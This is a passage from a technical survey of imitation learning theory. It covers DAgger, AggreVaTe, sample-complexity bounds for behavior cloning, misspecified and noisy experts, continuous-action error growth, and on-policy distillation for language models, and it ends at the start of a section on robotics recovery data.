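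DAgger also has to let the learner make mistakes, which is safe in a racing game, where a kart that falls off the track reappears in the center, but a real car may hit something. A higher β, the expert's share of control, makes the early rounds safer, but the theory requires β to shrink, so the learner eventually has to act alone. Some later methods instead let a person take over the controls.

### AggreVaTe and the cost of different mistakes

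DAgger gives every disagreement with the expert the same weight. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) shows how this can go wrong with the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps going straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

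Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures the cost of an action. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen step, then tries some action, perhaps picked at random. The expert takes over and finishes the run, and the engineer records the total cost from that step on. This total estimates Q(s, a), the quantity in the definition of recoverability. As in DAgger, the engineer adds the result to the data from earlier rounds. The engineer then trains the next policy to choose actions with a low expected cost, so an action that leads off the cliff counts for far more than a slightly clumsy turn.

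With enough rounds, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_class,

where ε_class is the smallest average excess cost that any policy in the class could achieve on the collected states, compared with taking the cheapest action in each state. The factor μ has gone. In the switching proof, DAgger limits the cost of each disagreement by its worst possible value, whereas AggreVaTe works with the cost itself. Irreversible mistakes remain expensive, however. If no policy in the class can reliably avoid the ditch, ε_class will be large.

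*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) treats DAgger as a special case of AggreVaTe in which the cost of an action is its distance from the expert's action. It also measures ε_class against the expert's choices instead of the lowest-cost actions. ε_class can then be negative if some policy in the class improves on the expert, so the guarantee allows a learner to outperform its expert.

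AggreVaTe can fail when the expert is much more capable than the learner. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safer one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so its recorded costs make that road look better. But if no policy in the learner's class can stay on the narrow road, the learner may choose it and eventually fall, even though it could have reached the goal by the long road.

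AggreVaTe also gets less data from each run. A 1,000-step run gives DAgger 1,000 labeled states but may give AggreVaTe only one cost estimate, and the engineer must have a way to measure the cost. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy first and AggreVaTe to refine it. Collecting enough data is less of a problem in tasks such as sequence labeling, where a program can often calculate the expert's remaining cost without finishing the run.

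## Does behavior cloning have to pay the quadratic price?

The T²ε limit takes the learner's error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead started from the number of demonstrations and found that cloning often avoids quadratic growth. Their main result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the learner's class of policies contains the expert (the *realizable* case), and that the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations that is enough to keep the extra cost below a given level grows in proportion to T if every step can carry a cost, and does not grow with T if the total cost of a run has a fixed limit.

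### Counting runs instead of steps

Π is the class of policies that training can choose from, |Π| is the number of policies in it, and n is the number of demonstrations. The older calculation uses standard results on supervised learning to estimate the cloned policy's error rate per step at about log|Π|/n, then applies the T²ε theorem to get an extra cost of T² log|Π|/n. Longer demonstrations may not lower the error rate, because decisions within a run depend on one another. For example, a car that starts on a straight road may see nothing else for 1,500 images, so in the worst case the additional labels add no information.

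Foster and colleagues note that neither step can be improved on its own. But the two steps have different worst cases, which need not occur together. Suppose the learner would disagree with the expert at some point in 1% of the expert's runs. Its error rate ε is 0.01 if it disagrees at every step of those runs, and 0.01/T if it disagrees only once in each. Either way, 99% of runs go exactly as the expert's would, so the extra cost is at most 0.01T. The T²ε theorem gives the same limit when the learner disagrees once in each of those runs, but gives 0.01T² when it disagrees at every step.

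It is therefore better to bound the share of runs with any disagreement directly. In the simplest case, every policy in Π is deterministic and training picks one that matches all n demonstrations. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert in more than a share p of runs. The chance that it nevertheless matches n independent demonstrations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−pn). There are at most |Π| such candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

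p = log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The value of p no longer depends on the horizon, because each demonstration is now a single test that a candidate passes or fails. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, p is 1.7%. For a minute of driving with 1,500 decisions, the extra cost is at most about 25 if each decision can cost 1, and at most 0.017 if the run is scored only as a success or a failure. The older calculation, with 1.7% as ε, gives a limit of about 38,000, although the run cannot cost more than 1,500.

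### Why logarithmic loss works

Most neural-network policies output probabilities, and engineers commonly train them with *logarithmic loss*, the same loss used for language models. For each step of a demonstration, this loss is log(1/π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives the expert's action a in state s.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Over a whole demonstration, that product is the probability that the policy would make all of the expert's choices. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps would reproduce the full run 37% of the time, and a policy at 0.9999 per step would do so 90% of the time. Minimizing the total loss therefore fits the probability of whole runs, even though the loss is calculated one step at a time.

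Foster and colleagues' proof has three parts. The first uses the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are by adding up (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs. Standard statistical results show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, logarithmic loss brings this distance between the learner's runs and the expert's down to 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n or less. Next, if the expert is deterministic, the chance that the learner ever disagrees with it is at most four times this distance. Finally, a disagreement adds at most R, the largest total cost that a run can have. Allowing for some slack in the constants, the result is

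J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

This argument accounts for covariate shift, even though training measures disagreements in the expert's runs and the cost arises in the learner's. As in the proof of the T²ε limit, the expert's and learner's runs match until the first disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same in both. The bound assigns the maximum cost, R, to every run that contains a disagreement, whatever happens after it.

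The T²ε theorem remains true. When the toy road grew from 100 steps to 1,000 and ε stayed at 0.001, the expected cost rose from 4.9 to 368. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the new result instead limits the chance of making any mistake. If that chance stays at 9.5%, the error rate on the longer road must be about 0.0001, and the expected cost is 48, roughly ten times that of the short road. T²ε also rises tenfold, from 10 to 100.

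The elimination argument for deterministic policies used no logarithms, so training on a count of mistakes also works if it removes all of them. Foster and colleagues show that if training instead leaves an avoidable error rate of ε_opt per step, the performance gap can grow by as much as RTε_opt. With logarithmic loss, ending training with a total loss ε_opt above the minimum, measured over a whole run of the policy, adds only a multiple of Rε_opt. But if training leaves an excess loss of ε_opt at every step, the total excess grows with T, and the guarantee again has a factor of RT.

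### The four cases

The size of the policy class can depend on the horizon. For example, forward training uses a separate policy for each step. With K candidate policies per step, there are K^T combinations, so log|Π| equals T log K. Foster and colleagues' results for deterministic experts fall into four cases. In the table, C is log|Π| when all steps share parameters, c is log K, and the formulas omit constants.

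| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at most R, however long the run | Extra cost RC/n; demonstrations do not grow with T | Extra cost TRc/n; demonstrations grow with T |
| Every step can cost 1, so R = T | Extra cost TC/n; demonstrations grow with T | Extra cost T²c/n; demonstrations grow with T² |

The performance gap between behavior cloning and the expert grows quadratically with the number of steps only when the learner can lose reward at every step and nothing learned at one step applies to another. A network that steers from camera images uses the same weights throughout the drive, and a transformer, the standard type of language model, uses the same weights for every token, so what either learns at one step can apply to others.

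In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) had already proved linear growth for experts that follow a linear rule with the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues extended this result to general policy classes and to a training method that engineers already use.

### Where the quadratic price is real

In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues analyzed the *tabular* setting, in which the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state at each time step. Knowing one entry gives no information about the others. With |S| states, a policy cloned from a deterministic expert does worse than the expert by at most order |S|T²/n, and they proved that no method can guarantee a smaller gap in general.

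*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* explains the quadratic growth informally. At each step, the learner has a chance of about |S|/n of reaching an entry that no demonstration filled in. By step t, its chance of having made a mistake is about |S|t/n. If it loses 1 at every step after a mistake, its total loss over T steps is of order |S|T²/n. This is the bottom-right case of the table, since the number of entries grows with T. If the same |S| entries applied at every step, the growth would be linear.

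Letting the learner ask the expert for labels while it acts does not improve the 2020 worst case. The worst-case example has a bad state that earns no reward and that even the expert could not leave, like the ditch on the toy road. The 2021 paper therefore added the recoverability condition from the analysis of DAgger. Under this condition, an interactive learner can reduce its shortfall in reward relative to the expert to about μ|S|T/n, but a learner with only recorded demonstrations may still fall short by |S|T²/n.

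Knowing the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD algorithm copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere, it picks actions that make the learner's distribution of states resemble the expert's. The learner can plan a route back to familiar states, so an early mistake need not spoil the rest of the run. This reduces the performance gap between learner and expert to order |S|T^1.5/n, and the follow-up paper proved that the exponent of 1.5 can't be improved in general when there are at least three states.

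In a problem with 100 states and 1,000 steps, a million demonstrations give a limit of 100 for behavior cloning, 3.2 for a learner that knows the dynamics, and 0.1 for an interactive learner when μ is 1. These figures ignore constants and logarithms.

### What access to the expert can add

For policies that share parameters, Foster and colleagues proved that interaction cannot improve the general guarantee. There are tasks with two states, two actions and two possible experts in which every algorithm does worse than the expert by at least order T/n. This holds even when μ is 1 and the learner can ask the expert for labels in every run.

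For example, suppose one run in n starts in a rare state and stays there, and the two possible experts differ only in what they do in that state. There is about a 37% chance that none of the n training runs starts there, in which case the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it incurs a loss of 1 at every step in runs that start in the rare state, which averages to T/n per run. The expert would have given the right label for that state, but the learner never reached it during training.

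Cloning achieves order T/n when log|Π| is fixed, so DAgger can't improve on it by this measure. Foster and colleagues' analysis of DAgger with logarithmic loss gives a performance gap from the expert of about μT log|Π|/n when steps share parameters, which is no better than cloning unless μ is below 1. With a separate policy for each step, the gap is μTc/n, compared with T²c/n for cloning, which is consistent with the tabular results.

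These results concern the hardest task in a class, so DAgger may still outperform behavior cloning on a particular task. But they weaken the usual explanation of why it does. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) likewise concludes that analyzing how errors propagate does not seem sufficient to capture the benefits of interaction.

### Experts that do not always act the same way

The argument so far needs a deterministic expert. Two copies of a driver who brakes at random would disagree with each other, so a disagreement no longer indicates a mistake. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a limit on the extra cost that is roughly

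√(σ² log|Π|/n) + R log|Π|/n,

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected cost of the run. For a deterministic expert σ² is zero, which recovers the earlier result.

σ² is never more than R². If the total cost has a fixed limit, the guarantee therefore still doesn't depend on the horizon. But the extra cost now falls with the square root of n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can cost 1, σ² can be as large as T² and the extra cost is of order T√(log|Π|/n). Keeping that below a fixed amount requires a number of demonstrations that grows with T², even with shared parameters. Foster and colleagues proved that interactive methods cannot avoid this in the worst case either.

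Many experts who randomize their actions are easier to copy. If a driver randomly passes obstacles on the left or right and both sides are equally good, these choices add nothing to σ². And if no single action can raise or lower the expected cost by more than a constant, the number of demonstrations needed again grows only linearly with T.

### The experiments

Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to copy other neural networks at different horizons T. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at about 1 at every horizon. If the theory is right, the gap between expert and learner should stay constant as T grows. Under a quadratic law, the gap would grow in proportion to T, at least until the learner had little reward left to lose.

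Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d and BeamRider. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking right without falling. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies, choosing among nine actions based on the screen image. The gap stayed roughly flat in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contained more examples and the task was no harder.

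The language task used strings of three kinds of brackets. A small transformer received the start of a string and had to close every open bracket in the right order, using exactly T symbols. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The detailed results show that the gap clearly grew with the horizon, although Foster and colleagues' introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of the horizon, with some nuance.

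Their explanation is that longer strings are harder to complete, so the policy class has to be larger. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product rose with T in the bracket task. It rose much less in a simple game about steering a car around obstacles, where the gap also grew only slightly. This fits the theory, but two tasks and an indirect measure are weak evidence for it.

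The Walker2d and BeamRider results are good evidence that cloning need not suffer quadratic growth, but they don't show how often it does in practice. The learner always had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy. The experiments also did not include DAgger. Walker2d falls outside the strict theory because its actions are continuous and the expert was deterministic. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports that neither counting mistakes nor logarithmic loss works for that combination in general.

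### The assumptions behind the result

| Assumption | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|
| The policy class contains the expert | Human experts who use information or skills that the learner lacks |
| The expert is deterministic | Most human driving and writing |
| All steps share parameters | Rarely, since nearly all neural-network policies do this |
| The policy class does not have to grow with T | Longer tasks that are also harder, such as the bracket task |
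| Training gets close to the lowest loss over whole runs | Large networks and long runs |
| The demonstrations are independent and record the expert's intended actions | Repetitive data, and data with slips or wrong labels |
| The learner can match the expert's actions exactly | Steering angles and robot joints |
| The task in use is the same as in the demonstrations | New roads, software or users |
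| The total cost has a fixed limit (only for the result that does not depend on T) | Tasks where every moment counts, such as staying on the road |

Real systems probably break the first assumption most often. If even the best policy in the class has an error rate of ε on the expert's states, a policy cloned by minimizing the number of mistakes can again fall short of the expert by as much as RTε, or T²ε when every step counts toward the total. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound for this case that includes a term no number of demonstrations can remove. Errors in the data can be even worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that if the recorded expert makes random errors at a rate well above 1/T, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

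The theorem is also more useful for showing how the data requirement grows than for estimating how much data is needed. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has a log|Π| of about 11 million, so the formula gives no useful guarantee without many millions of demonstrations. Networks of that size often learn from far fewer, for reasons that counting the possible policies does not capture.

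Finally, n counts whole demonstrations, which get longer as T grows. In the linear case, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many demonstrations, each with ten times as many decisions, so the expert provides a hundred times as many labels. An interactive learner could instead ask for labels in only a few states of each run. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures the expert's effort by the number of labeled states and proves that, by that measure, a variant of DAgger can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

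## When do labels on the learner's own states still help?

Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, access to the expert during training adds little to behavior cloning. Their result assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert, that the demonstrations are clean, and that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly. Yet engineers often report that DAgger and its variants work better than cloning. Each of the main explanations drops one of these assumptions.

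Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, and cloning succeeds given enough demonstrations. In the middle regime, which they call "Goldilocks", no policy in the class matches the expert, but the demonstrations cover every state the learner reaches, so a simulator is enough to correct the shift. In the hard regime, the learner also reaches states that no demonstration covers, so it needs an expert to label them.

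Misspecification therefore separates the easy regime from the other two. Even in the easy regime, noisy experts or continuous actions can raise the number of demonstrations needed beyond what anyone could collect.

### Testing the easy regime

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the easy regime on language models. To ensure that the student could represent the teacher, they trained a small model with outcome-reward reinforcement learning and used it to teach fresh copies of the original model. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and another by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

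The tasks were Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), GSM8K (school-level word problems), and DeepScaleR (harder mathematics problems). On all three, the fine-tuned student matched its teacher, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster.

Fine-tuning did much worse with outside teachers. On Countdown, Zhang and colleagues trained a student on the dataset's solutions. On GSM8K, they used answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Both students fell well short of their teachers. The GSM8K student also lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while a student with a homemade teacher lost at most 0.5 points.

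These results support Foster and colleagues' theory, but the experiment changed more than one thing at once. A teacher made from the student is easy for the student to represent, and it is also very similar to the student at the start of training. A teacher with the same architecture but a different training history would be just as easy to represent and might be harder to copy. Zhang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning works poorly with outside teachers, but they did not test whether on-policy distillation, which trains on the student's own text, would fix the problem.

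### When no policy in the class matches the expert

If the class does not contain the expert, even its best policy has some error, and the trained policy may have more. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how much more in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Like Foster and colleagues, they measured the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's. If the closest policy in the class is at distance d, a method with approximation factor C produces a policy at a distance of at most about C × d, plus an error that vanishes as the number of demonstrations grows.

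For cloning with logarithmic loss, C can grow in proportion to the horizon T. If T is 1,000 and d is one in a million, the cloned policy may end up at a distance of about one in a thousand. The limit on lost performance depends on the square root of the distance, so on a task scored from 0 to 1, this increase in distance raises the limit from about 0.001 to about 0.03, ignoring constants.

Cloning can do even worse, because logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If a policy gives zero probability to an action the expert took once in a million runs, its loss is infinite, however well it fits everything else. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which cloning learns nothing useful for this reason, even though the class contains a good policy. If every policy in the class gives each action at least 1/W of the probability the expert gives it, C is at most about T log W for a fixed chance of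 success.

Demonstrations alone contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted a statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares each candidate policy with every rival. It takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to a whole run and passes it through a function that stays between −1 and 1, so no single run can dominate the comparison. C then stays constant as T grows. But the method has to find the candidate that does best against its toughest rival, which is impractical for large policy classes.

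More practical changes help less. If engineers can read the expert model's probabilities, they can mix a little of them into the learner's during training, which keeps the loss finite and makes C roughly proportional to T, ignoring logarithms. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that methods which fit the policy one step at a time cannot do better in general, even with complete knowledge of the expert. This limit also applies to forward training, even though that method collects labels on the learner's own states.

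The barrier may matter little in practice. The proof uses a separate policy for each step, and the closest policy in its example is 2^(−T) away from the expert. For T = 100 steps, that distance is about 10^(−30), and multiplying it by 100 would make no visible difference.

Assuming a standard conjecture from cryptography, no computationally efficient algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of T for a simple family of language models with fixed features and learned weights. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can still reduce C to T/K for any constant K.

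Misspecification can therefore bring back the horizon dependence that Foster and colleagues removed. But this analysis does not show that an interactive expert would help, since the ρ-estimator needs only recorded demonstrations.

### When the closest policy is not the best one

Zhang and colleagues argue that distance from the expert is a poor guide to performance, because two models can write very differently and score about the same. They compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 answers from each model to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Based on length alone, the total variation distance between the models' answers was at least 30%. The share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy differed by only about 5.5 points.

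They then proved that offline learning has a weakness under misspecification even when each run has a single decision. In a simplified version of their example, a teacher answers a prompt with A 99% of the time, but the student can't produce A. The rest of the time the teacher answers B or C, whichever is correct, and the student can produce both. A also counts as correct, so the teacher always gets full marks, and so would the best student.

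Suppose a teacher either always answers A or answers B 1% of the time. If it does sometimes answer B, a student trained on 100 of its sampled answers still has about a 37% chance of seeing only A. If the student instead generates B and the teacher computes its probability, the result is either 1% or zero, so one label is enough to distinguish the two cases.

In general, any offline method can fall short of the best student by an amount of order

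C_e log|Π|/n,

up to the maximum possible loss. Here n and |Π| again count the demonstrations and the candidate policies, and C_e is the largest ratio between the probability that the best student gives an answer and the probability that the teacher gives it. C_e is 100 in the example and 1 in the easy regime.

This is compatible with Rohatgi and colleagues' result for the ρ-estimator, which guarantees a policy whose distance from the teacher is within a constant factor of the closest policy's. In the example, even the correct student has a squared Hellinger distance of 1.8 from the teacher, out of a maximum of 2, so the wrong student also satisfies the guarantee.

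The example also differs from the problem DAgger was designed to solve. With one decision per run, errors cannot compound, and the student faces the same prompts as the teacher. A DAgger-style label would not help, because sampling the teacher's own answer would again give A 99% of the time. The benefit comes from the teacher scoring an answer that the student proposed. A student given the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer would also find the right one without generating any. Long answers are too numerous to list, so the student has to propose some of them.

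Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for the online method applies to an algorithm that is not strictly on-policy either, because the student's starting model generates all the answers that the teacher scores. The amount of data needed depends on how rarely the starting model produces the answers the best student would give. If it almost never does, the method gains little.

### When the teacher's score is misleading

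A teacher's score is useful only if it leads the student toward answers that earn a high reward. Zhang and colleagues split the score for each answer into three parts:

score = α × reward + other preferences + a constant for the prompt.

The other preferences might include one for short answers. Suppose the student's average score is within ε of the best possible, and students this close can gain at most δ over the best student from these other preferences. Then the student's expected reward is at most (ε + δ)/α below the best student's. The other preferences do no harm if they are weak or if the student cannot act on them.

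In a small example of how this can fail, an action is a point on a plane and earns a reward of 1 if it lies on or above the horizontal axis. The teacher's actions scatter around (−2, 2), so about 98% of them earn the reward. On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the student's and teacher's probabilities on answers the student writes.

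If the student's actions must center on the vertical axis, the closest match is (0, 2), and the student does as well as the teacher. If they must center on the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, the closest match is (0, 0), and the student earns the reward only half the time. Moving up the diagonal would bring the student's success rate close to 100% but take it further from the teacher.

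Fine-tuning on unlimited data would reach the same points, because the KL divergence between two such distributions is the same in both directions. The example therefore shows that imitating a teacher under misspecification can be dangerous, but neither method has an advantage in it.

The choice of teacher mattered in practice too. Zhang and colleagues distilled each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their estimate of the reward limit was also better for the Skywork teacher. However, they needed the true rewards to calculate it, so an engineer could use it to choose a teacher only if they already had a way to grade answers.

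An expert could instead supply the value of each action, which is its expected result, as in Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe. With a single decision, the value of an answer is its reward, with no other preferences mixed in, so a student within ε of the best score is also within ε of the best reward. On longer tasks, the value is the expected result if the expert finishes the run, which can mislead a weaker learner, as in Ross and Bagnell's example of a narrow road between cliffs.

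### When the expert makes random errors

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* keeps the expert in the learner's class but assumes that the recorded expert sometimes slips. At each step it follows a clean expert with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The aim is to match the clean expert. For a deterministic clean expert and known noise, the limit on the squared Hellinger distance from cloning is, ignoring constants,

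(1 − η)^(−(T+2)) × log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where δ is now the accepted chance of failure. To keep the same guarantee as the task gets longer, n has to grow with the first factor. A matching lower bound shows that no offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

| Horizon T | Factor for η = 0.001 | Factor for η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2 × 10²² |
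| 10,000 | 22,000 | 6 × 10²²² |

Noise is mostly harmless while η is below 1/T, because a typical run then contains no slip. Above that level, clean runs quickly become rare. If one slip permanently takes a run off the correct path and η = 0.05, about 6 of 1,000 recordings are still on the path at step 100, and probably none at step 150. The learner then has no examples of the correct late actions in the states where it needs them.

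A learner that can query the expert avoids this problem. Once it has mastered the first 99 steps, it reaches step 100 on the correct path in every run. The noisy expert gives the right answer there 95% of the time, so repeating the query a few times is enough to identify the right answer. The expert's slips still affect the labels, but they no longer affect which states the learner sees.

With known noise, the paper's online algorithm, NAIL, needs a number of runs that grows no faster than T², whether the expert is random or deterministic. In general, no algorithm can do better than linear growth in T. For a deterministic expert, a second algorithm works even when the noise is unknown, and the amount of data it needs does not grow with T.

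That second algorithm relies on the correct action remaining the most common answer. The correct action has a probability of at least 1 − η, and if the noise never gives any one action a probability above ρ, each wrong action has a probability of at most ηρ. The correct action therefore stays ahead as long as η(1 + ρ) < 1. This makes a systematic bias much harder to remove than random slips. An expert that always makes the same mistake can be wrong almost half the time, while one whose mistakes spread evenly over 100 actions can be wrong almost 99% of the time, because no single error becomes common.

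### Two tests with noisy teachers

The first experiment used small one-layer networks to compute sums of 31 numbers modulo 7. The model wrote down each running total before the final answer. In the noisy version, each total had a 20% chance of being corrupted, and the teacher's output was random after the first wrong total. Only about 0.3% of the teacher's runs were fully correct.

With a clean teacher, fine-tuning learned fastest, in line with Foster and colleagues' theory. With the noisy teacher, fine-tuning learned nothing even after a million runs, and standard on-policy distillation also failed. Only two variants based on NAIL solved the task, both with perfect accuracy. Standard distillation samples each token from the student's probabilities, while the NAIL variants always take the student's most likely token, so the student makes fewer accidental errors while writing.

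Those accidental errors were especially harmful here because the researchers also made the teacher's feedback random after any wrong total by the student. One form of standard distillation gets a token from the teacher at each point in the student's text, much as DAgger gets a label from an expert. This method stayed near chance even without added noise. DAgger depends on an expert who can give the right action after a mistake, which this teacher could not do. The experiment therefore shows that training on the student's own text is not enough, because the student also needs to reach states where the teacher's answer is informative.

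A small amount of noise sometimes improved fine-tuning in shorter or less noisy versions of the task. The paper suggests that slips expose the learner to unusual states, as deliberately disturbed demonstrations do in robotics. That explanation is doubtful here because the labels after a slip were random.

The second experiment used GSM8K, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. At its normal setting, the teacher solved about 60% of the test problems, and the student solved 9% before training. All the on-policy methods beat fine-tuning, and the best reached about 40%. The researchers then made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to 4. At 4, the teacher solved none of the problems and often wrote meaningless characters.

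Fine-tuning and standard distillation failed with this teacher. According to the main text, only the reverse-KL variant of NAIL worked, but according to the appendix, both variants improved on the student's starting accuracy.

These tests are weak evidence about ordinary training, because an engineer who controls the teacher can lower its temperature to reduce the noise. And because the normal teacher is almost four times the size of the student, misspecification could explain why distillation beat fine-tuning even when no noise was added. The theory is more relevant to recordings in which the expert's mistakes cannot be prevented, such as human driving or people's written solutions. But it describes a worst case. If the human expert recovers from slips, the recordings will include correct actions later in the run, and perhaps useful examples of recovery.

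### When actions are continuous

With continuous actions such as steering angles, the learner is slightly wrong at nearly every step, so its performance depends on whether these small errors fade or grow. If a sideways error of one millimeter grew by 10% at each step, it would reach almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such growth can occur even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The expert is smooth and deterministic, so similar states lead to similar actions. Even if the learner's policy is also smooth and deterministic, its error when it is in control can exceed the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Adding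 random noise does not help if the noise is the same in every state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. The learner has too few demonstrations to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. A smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded states must therefore destabilize one of the systems, and small errors then grow from step to step.

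This applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning. It doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly in most runs.

In a simulation of this kind of system, the error of a policy cloned with an ordinary neural network grew as predicted. Taking random actions or no action did worse at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both eventually beat all the learned policies. The learned policies reacted to the state in a way that amplified their own deviations.

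Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways around the result:

- Action chunking means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without checking the state in between. The learner cannot amplify a deviation that it doesn't react to, and a stable system has time to damp it.
- Diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so their randomness can vary with the state. In the simulation they did better than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further.
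- If the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states, ordinary cloning has only limited error growth. This works even if the system is unstable without the expert.

Spread-out recordings serve the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted camera images. Without such data, exponential error growth can be unavoidable in an unstable system for any learner that has only demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses.

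The simulated system was built to be difficult, so these results don't show how often real robots behave this way. The proof also doesn't show that the learner needs more labels. In the example with two systems, the learner lacks information about how the system responds to its actions, and a trial run without an expert might reveal this. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner given the dynamics could avoid the problem, although the calculation might be slow. This resembles Spencer and colleagues' middle regime, where a simulator can replace further queries to the expert.

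### Telling the explanations apart

Studies disagree most clearly about whether on-policy distillation still beats fine-tuning when the teacher has the same architecture as the student. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* cites earlier reports that it does, and proposes noise as the reason. Zhang and colleagues found no advantage in that setting. The first paper's own results partly agree with theirs, because fine-tuning learned sums fastest when the teacher was noise-free.

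However, Zhang and colleagues' results don't rule out the noise explanation. Their teachers made errors too, and the noise theory predicts that a suitable online method would let the student outperform such a teacher. Zhang and colleagues tested only standard distillation, which also failed in the noise experiments. To check this prediction, they would have needed to test a student that always takes its most likely token.

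An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the teacher, the noise and the length of the task independently. The teachers should include one made from the student, one with the same architecture but a different training history, and one much larger model. For each, researchers would compare fine-tuning with on-policy training, using the same prompts and the same number of teacher-labeled tokens. The explanations predict an advantage for on-policy training in different cases:

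| Explanation | Teacher made from the student, no added noise, long task | Much larger teacher, no added noise, short task | Teacher made from the student, 5% random errors, long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors compound even with clean, realizable data | Yes | Little | Yes |
| The student cannot represent the teacher | No | Yes | No |
| The teacher makes random errors | No | No | Yes |

The comparison needs two controls. The first is a student trained on the teacher's text with the teacher's full probabilities for every token. If it does as well as the on-policy student, the gain came from richer feedback and did not require the student's own states. The second is to have some on-policy students sample their tokens and others always take the most likely one, since that choice decided the result in the noise experiments.

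Continuous actions need a separate test on a physical system or an accurate simulator. One learner would get trial runs without expert labels, and another would get the same runs with labels. If both improve equally, the demonstrations lacked information about the system's dynamics. If only the second improves, the learner needed the expert's corrections.

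## How are robots and vehicles taught to recover?

DAgger needs a person to label every state while a half-trained machine is in control. This is difficult, and it is unsafe with a real car or robot arm. Roboticists have kept DAgger's central idea of training on states that the learner's mistakes lead to, but they have found easier ways for people to provide the data.

### Labeling without control

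When a driver's steering is recorded as labels but doesn't control the car, the car seems to the driver to respond late or not at all. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) call this perceived actuator lag in *HG-DAgger* and expect it to make the labels worse. For instance, a driver who thinks the steering is slow may turn too far, and the learner would then copy the exaggerated turn.

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act on memory as well as on what they currently see, so they may label the same state differently on two occasions.

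These problems disappear when the expert is a program. *GN0* (2026), which trains agents to navigate from images and instructions, uses DAgger almost in its original form. The agent explores, and a route planner labels every state the agent visits.

### Off-path data without a human expert

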